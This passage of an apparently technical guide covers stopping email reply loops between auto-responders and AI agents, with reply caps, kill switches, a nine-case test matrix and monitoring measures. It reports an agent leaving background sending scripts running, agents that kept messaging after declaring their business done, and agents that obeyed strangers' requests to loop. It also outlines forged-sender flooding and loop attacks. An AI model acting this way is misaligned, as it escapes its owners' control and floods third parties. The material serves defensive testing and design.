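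Nylas adds an hourly cap of 50 in the agent's own code, because a loop could otherwise use up a day's allowance in minutes. The loop with the seed supplier's changing addresses, at one notice every ten seconds, would reach 50 in about eight minutes. The sample code keeps its count in memory, so a restart resets it to zero. Storing the count in a database would prevent this.

In its launch announcement, AgentMail offers agents "No restrictive rate/sending limits", alongside permissions and guardrails. Customers of a service without restrictive limits may have to limit replies themselves.

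The right limit depends on how many messages the agent normally sends. An agent that usually sends 40 a day could have a limit of 80. When it reaches the limit, it should save further replies as drafts so that the owner can send the genuine ones later.

A slow loop may never reach the cap, so the owner also needs a regular report. Even at 30 tokens a message, Ash and Flux would each have sent only about 111 messages a day, well under Nylas's cap of 200. A daily line such as "22 messages exchanged with Flux, none from a person" would have revealed the loop on its first full day.

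AgentMail's *How do I build a human-in-the-loop workflow?* suggests copying a person on every email the agent sends. This works for a few messages a day, but a manager who receives 200 will probably stop reading them. The copies can also trigger automatic replies. When the manager is on holiday, their responder checks whether a message lists their address as a recipient. The agent's mail passes because the address is in the Cc field, so the responder sends the agent a notice unless another check stops it. A blind copy usually avoids this by keeping the manager's address out of the header.

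The alert must not go to a mailbox that the agent answers, or the agent may reply to it. One alert per incident is enough. It should come with a switch that immediately stops all sending, including from background scripts such as the two that Ash left running. Giving each agent its own account makes this easier, because the owner can withdraw one agent's access without affecting anyone else.

### Whether a model can detect the loop itself

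A capable model might make some of these limits unnecessary by recognising a pointless exchange and ending it. The best evidence comes from Ada, a company whose AI agents answer customers' emails. *Auto-reply detection* (Algor and Belyea, 2026) reports that Ada's header checks missed some out-of-office notices, and the resulting loops ran to thousands of turns. Ada then gave the model a tool for ending email conversations and told it to use it on automatic messages. The model also classifies each of these messages as an out-of-office notice, a confirmation, a promotion, another bot or something else.

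Ada's engineers considered classifying each message in a separate step before the agent processed it. This would have guaranteed a check on every message, but the check would not have used the rest of the conversation. They instead let the agent's model decide when to use the tool as it worked, because the full history helps with loops and with conversations that make no progress. However, the model may not use the tool when it should.

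In tests on past conversations, the model recognised automatic messages consistently and without false positives. In use, it detects about 8,000 a week, including types that its instructions don't describe, such as an automated event invitation. These results are good evidence that a model can catch notices that lack proper headers, but weaker evidence about loops between agents, because Algor and Belyea don't report how many of the 8,000 came from other bots or how many automatic messages the model missed.

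The recorded cases give mixed evidence on whether agents can stop a loop themselves. Flux corrected its own confusion and stopped, while Claudius and Seymour Cash kept talking after declaring their business complete. The agents in the nine-day loop might have continued even if they had recognised the problem, since each was doing what somebody had asked. Nylas takes the firmest position, telling builders that they "can't trust the model to police itself".

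A counter that limits an agent's replies takes almost no computing power and still works when the model is wrong, so it is worth having even alongside a very good detector. The model's judgement is also worth using, because it catches messages that no header check would.

The model also needs a tool that ends the exchange, like Ada's, and the surrounding software must not restart the exchange afterward. Ada can send a satisfaction survey as soon as the model is confident that a conversation has ended. If the other party is a program, it may reply to the survey, so builders who copy this design should send surveys only to people.

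## Testing a responder for loops

A responder can have every check and limit described so far and still loop, because a check may never run or a limit may count the wrong thing. A builder can find these faults before release by testing the responder with partners likely to cause a loop and counting the messages it sends.

### Setting up the tests

The tests should run on a mail server that can't deliver to the outside world, so that a failure doesn't flood a stranger's mailbox. A relay program between the responder and its partner starts the exchange, counts the messages and cuts the exchange off if it goes on too long. Pan, Ascheman and Rossow (2024), in *Loopy Hell(ow)*, used such a relay to test pairs of internet servers. It sent each server at most three packets a second and stopped once it had counted more than 25. That cutoff is too low for a responder limited to 80 messages a day,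 because the test would end before the responder reached its limit and couldn't distinguish it from a responder with no limit. A cutoff of 120 suits the examples below.

The relay should also be able to remove the marks of automatic mail, such as the Auto-Submitted field, the null return path and the list fields, to test whether the responder's counts still work when it fails to recognise automatic mail. Tests that leave the marks in place check whether the responder recognises them.

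For an AI agent, the tester should first replace the model with a few lines of code that reply to every message. Otherwise the model could end the loop by choosing to stop after three messages, and the tester wouldn't notice that the agent has no limit on replies.

Suppose Ana's holiday responder can send at most one notice a week to each address and 100 a day in total. The garden centre's AI agent can send at most 20 replies to one address before a staff member looks at the exchange, and 80 messages a day in total. The relay keeps the marks in tests 1 to 3 and removes them in the rest.

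| Test partner | Defence it exercises | The responder passes if | Most messages (notice / agent) | Failure in the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A copy of itself | Label, and the check for it | Only one copy replies | 1 / 1 | The two copies' addresses alternate |
| 2. An ordinary vacation program | Checks on incoming marks | It ignores the notice | 0 / 0 | A reply to a message marked "auto-replied" |
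| 3. A dead address that bounces | Null return path | It doesn't answer the bounce or try again | 1 / 1 | Bounces and replies alternate |
| 4. A list that returns its replies | Recognising its own messages | It ignores its own reply | 1 / 1 | A reply to the responder's own message |
| 5. A new address each time | Cap on all messages | It stops at the cap and alerts the owner | 100 / 80 | Many addresses at one domain, with one reply to each |
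| 6. A new thread each time | Count for each address across threads | It stops although every thread is new | 1 / 20 | Many threads with one address, with one reply in each |
| 7. A partner that answers once an hour | Memory that outlasts the gap | It stops at the usual limit | 1 / 20 | Evenly spaced replies past the limit |
| 8. A ring of three | Count of its own messages, whoever triggered them | Each member stops at its own limit | 1 / 20 each | Three addresses recur in the same order |
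| 9. A restart partway through | Counters stored on disk | The total before and after stays within the limit | 1 / 20 | The count drops to 0 while the exchange continues |

To pass, the responder must also stay silent afterwards, for longer than the interval between any scheduled checks that could make it write again.

### Where the results can mislead

The copy is a realistic test partner because two customers of the same software often write to each other. Zendesk describes two Zendesk accounts opening tickets and notifying each other in a continuous cycle. The copy also has the same faults as the original, so if the responder neither labels its replies nor checks for labels, both sides fail.

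The tester should then repeat test 1 with the marks removed. Each copy of Ana's responder should send one notice, and each copy of the agent should stop at 20 messages. On a chat platform that marks bot accounts, the counter that only a person can reset also applies, so the agent should stop at that counter's lower limit, for example 5.

Another variant is a message from the responder's own address. Zendesk prevents this by not allowing the company's support addresses in customer records. Otherwise the helpdesk could send notifications to itself, and each one would create another ticket or comment.

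In test 2, the exchange ends even if the responder fails the test, because an ordinary vacation program answers each address only once a week. The tester therefore has to check the responder's log for a reply, or turn off the vacation program's record of the addresses it has answered.

The log should also record why the responder did not reply. Zendesk's *Cause of suspension reference* lists separate codes for automated responses (3) and mail loops (4). If a labelled holiday notice is logged under code 4, the header check probably missed it and a later defence stopped it. According to Atlassian, Jira's log includes the name "Mail Loop Detector" when the count for an address stops a message.

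A responder that sends its replies with a null return path receives no bounce in test 3, so the tester can also send it a ready-made bounce to check how it handles one. In test 4, the tester must deliberately misconfigure the list to use its own address as the return path, and the list's post must name the recipient in the To field. Otherwise the responder may never send the list a reply that the list could send back.

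Tests 5 and 6 expose a common misunderstanding about AI agents' step limits. Toolkits for building agents let a developer limit the number of steps, but the limit may apply only to the work on one incoming message. According to *strands.types.agent*, limits in Strands Agents cover a single call, and the counts don't carry over when a program reuses the agent. OpenAI's *Running agents* likewise treats one run as one turn of the application. If each email starts a new run and each reply takes three steps, a limit of 25 steps per run will never stop the exchange.

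Test 7 takes 20 hours at one message an hour, because it must run until the 21st message, which the agent should ignore. A simulated clock can shorten the wait, but every part of the program that measures time must use it.

A ring can pass test 8 because the mail server, rather than the responders, stops the loop. The University of Oxford's *Email loops* describes a header field in Microsoft Exchange that counts how often automatic rules have forwarded, redirected or answered a message. Exchange allows three such actions on an organisation's own servers, and Oxford's Nexus365 system allows one. The field resembles Palme's travelling counter and could stop a ring of Exchange mailboxes before the responders' own limits apply. At least one member of the test ring should therefore write each message with a new header.

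For test 9, the tester can restart the agent after its 15th reply. If the restart clears the counter, the agent sends 20 more replies, for a total of 35. The tester can restart the agent again after the exchange has stopped, to see whether it finds the last unanswered message in its mailbox and starts replying again.

Once the limits pass their tests, the tester should put the real model back and repeat the tests, because the model's replies vary between runs. A model that fails to end one conversation in ten still has an almost 5% chance of passing 29 runs in a row, so even a long series of passes does not justify removing the counters.

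### Deliberate loops

A forged return path can start a mail loop between two responders. Moore warns that the standard's recommendations only limit the damage, because addresses are easy to forge and most responders reply without checking who sent the message.

The largest study of this kind of attack concerns internet servers rather than email. Pan and colleagues, at the German research centre CISPA, examined services that look up internet addresses (DNS), set clocks (NTP) and transfer files (TFTP), along with six older services. All of them can answer a packet without confirming where it came from. Some servers respond to an error message with another error message. If an attacker sends one of these servers a packet forged to look as if it came from another, the two can keep exchanging errors indefinitely.

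Internet packets carry a limit on how many routers may forward them, but it doesn't stop these loops, because every answer is a new packet. Email hop counts don't stop loops between holiday notices either, because each notice is a new message.

Pan and colleagues found about 296,000 vulnerable servers. The number of possible pairs is far larger, because any server with a given fault can loop with any other that shares it. One fault affected about 75,800 NTP servers, which could form 2.87 billion pairs. When the researchers tested samples through their relay, the loop continued past the cutoff in about 95% of NTP pairs, 85% of TFTP pairs and 70% of DNS pairs. *Loop DoS*, CISPA's 2024 announcement of the findings, says that nobody was known to have used the attack, and that even the attacker couldn't stop a loop once it had started.

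Most of these loops would disappear if servers never answered error messages. The TFTP standard already includes this rule, but many servers don't follow it. Limiting the rate of replies is a weaker remedy because it may only slow a loop, and an attacker can send another packet to restart a loop that has ended. A tester should therefore send the forged message again after the responder stops replying, and check that the responder's count still includes the earlier exchange.

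A forged sender can also do harm without a loop. In October 2025, KrebsOnSecurity (2025) received thousands of ticket confirmations within a few hours from hundreds of companies that used Zendesk. Somebody had submitted requests in the victim's name, and their helpdesks confirmed the requests automatically. Zendesk had rate limits, but the attack was spread over many accounts. If 300 helpdesks each send ten confirmations, the victim receives 3,000.

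The abuse continued, and Malwarebytes' *Spammers abuse Zendesk to flood inboxes with legitimate-looking emails, but why?* (2026) reports that some people received over 1,000 such emails. Nothing except checking the address before replying would have prevented these floods. Zendesk advises companies to accept tickets only from users they have added, and to remove certain placeholders from the first reply because they can copy an attacker's text into it. When a test request forges a stranger's address, the responder should not reply until the stranger confirms the request. If the business has to answer unknown people, the responder should send one short reply that contains none of the request's text.

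An attacker may not need to forge anything to start a loop between AI agents. The agents in the study by Shapira and colleagues carried out most requests from people who didn't own them, as long as the requests didn't look harmful, and an instruction to keep answering each other looked harmless. The tester should give the same instruction from a stranger's account. The agent passes if it refuses, or if it stops at its reply limit and the stranger can't reset the count. A reply limit doesn't protect against every attack by a stranger. In another of the study's tests, about ten emails with attachments of roughly 10 megabytes each disabled the agents' mail server.

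### Searching the code for missing limits

Tests cover only the partners that someone thought to try. Pan and colleagues couldn't test billions of pairs of servers, so they recorded how each server answered each kind of message, drew the results as a graph and searched it for cycles. IAL-Scan (short for "infinite agentic loop"), a tool released in July 2026, applies a similar idea to the source code of AI agents.

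The tool looks for feedback paths, in which the result of a step can cause the program to run that step again. It then checks for bound coverage, which means a fixed limit applies to the whole repeated path. A way out of the loop isn't enough if it depends on the model giving a suitable answer.

One of its findings was in an example assistant published by the chipmaker NVIDIA. The assistant runs in this way:

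1. The program sends the conversation to the model, along with a list of tools the model may use.
2. If the model asks for a tool or returns usable text, the loop ends.
3. If the answer is empty or malformed, the program adds the line "Respond with a real output." to the conversation and returns to step 1.

The loop can end at step 2, but nothing limits how often the program repeats step 3. If the model kept returning empty answers, the loop would keep running, and each attempt would process slightly more text because the conversation grows. A limit of three attempts would prevent this.

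A limit in the wrong place would not stop a loop. Suppose an agent may take at most ten steps on each draft, and a second program sends back every draft it rejects. Nothing limits the number of drafts, so the loop could continue indefinitely.

IAL-Scan scanned 6,549 public Python projects. An automatic analysis produced 340 candidates, which a language model reduced to 74. Two of the tool's developers read the code and confirmed 68 of these, in 47 projects. The other six were false alarms because the code had effective limits that the tool failed to recognise, such as a counter outside the loop. Of the confirmed faults, 14 were conversations between several agents with no limit on turns.

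Fewer than 1% of the projects had a confirmed fault, but the true share is probably higher. Comparison with two other methods revealed seven faults that IAL-Scan had missed. Repeat runs found only 64 and 60 of the 68 faults because the language model filtered the candidates differently. The figures count missing limits in code, not loops that occurred.

IAL-Scan can't find a loop between two separately owned agents. Each agent's code receives a message, sends a reply and finishes, so neither program contains a cycle. The cycle exists only when the two exchange mail, so to find it the scanner would need both programs and the information that they write to each other. Ana's and Ben's holiday responders would pass this kind of inspection for the same reason.

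It also can't detect whether a loop is pointless. If two agents in one project may exchange 1,000 messages, the path has a limit, so the tool reports nothing, even if the last 990 are just thank-yous. A scan is still useful before release, because it finds retry loops that no test with an outside correspondent would trigger.

### What to watch in service

The most useful measure is the longest run of consecutive messages with none from a human. The responder's program can calculate it every day for each conversation and each correspondent. It would have prevented the false alarm over Flux, because every run in that exchange was short. Since unlabelled automatic mail can be mistaken for a person's, the program should also report the longest run since the owner or a member of staff last looked.

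Several other figures help to locate a fault:

| Measure | Warning sign | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Replies to messages marked as automatic | Any, except to agreed partners | The header check isn't running |
| Automatic replies sent for each automatic message received | Close to 1 for any correspondent | A reply loop |
| Exchanges that a count stopped, not a header check | A sudden rise | A correspondent's new software doesn't label its mail |
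| New addresses at one domain | Dozens in an hour | A helpdesk that creates an address for each case |

The second measure estimates the gain. If the agent answers 48 of a supplier's 50 automatic messages, the figure is 0.96. If the supplier's system answers everything, the exchange ends only when the agent does not reply.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI (2026)* recommends three further signals for detecting that an agent is stuck on a task: an action and result that exactly match a recent pair, consecutive actions with a similarity score above 0.95, and no progress after a set number of steps. Exact matching misses reworded replies, and progress is harder to define for a conversation than for a task.

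The guide suggests telling a stuck agent that it seems to be repeating itself and should try a different approach. This could make a reply loop worse, because the agent might write a different reply when it needs to send none. Handing the conversation to a person, which the guide also suggests, is safer.

The operator should run the tests again after any change to the model, the mail provider or the channels the agent uses. For example, a new provider may remove the Auto-Submitted field from outgoing mail, and test 1 would reveal this before it could cause a loop with a customer's helpdesk.
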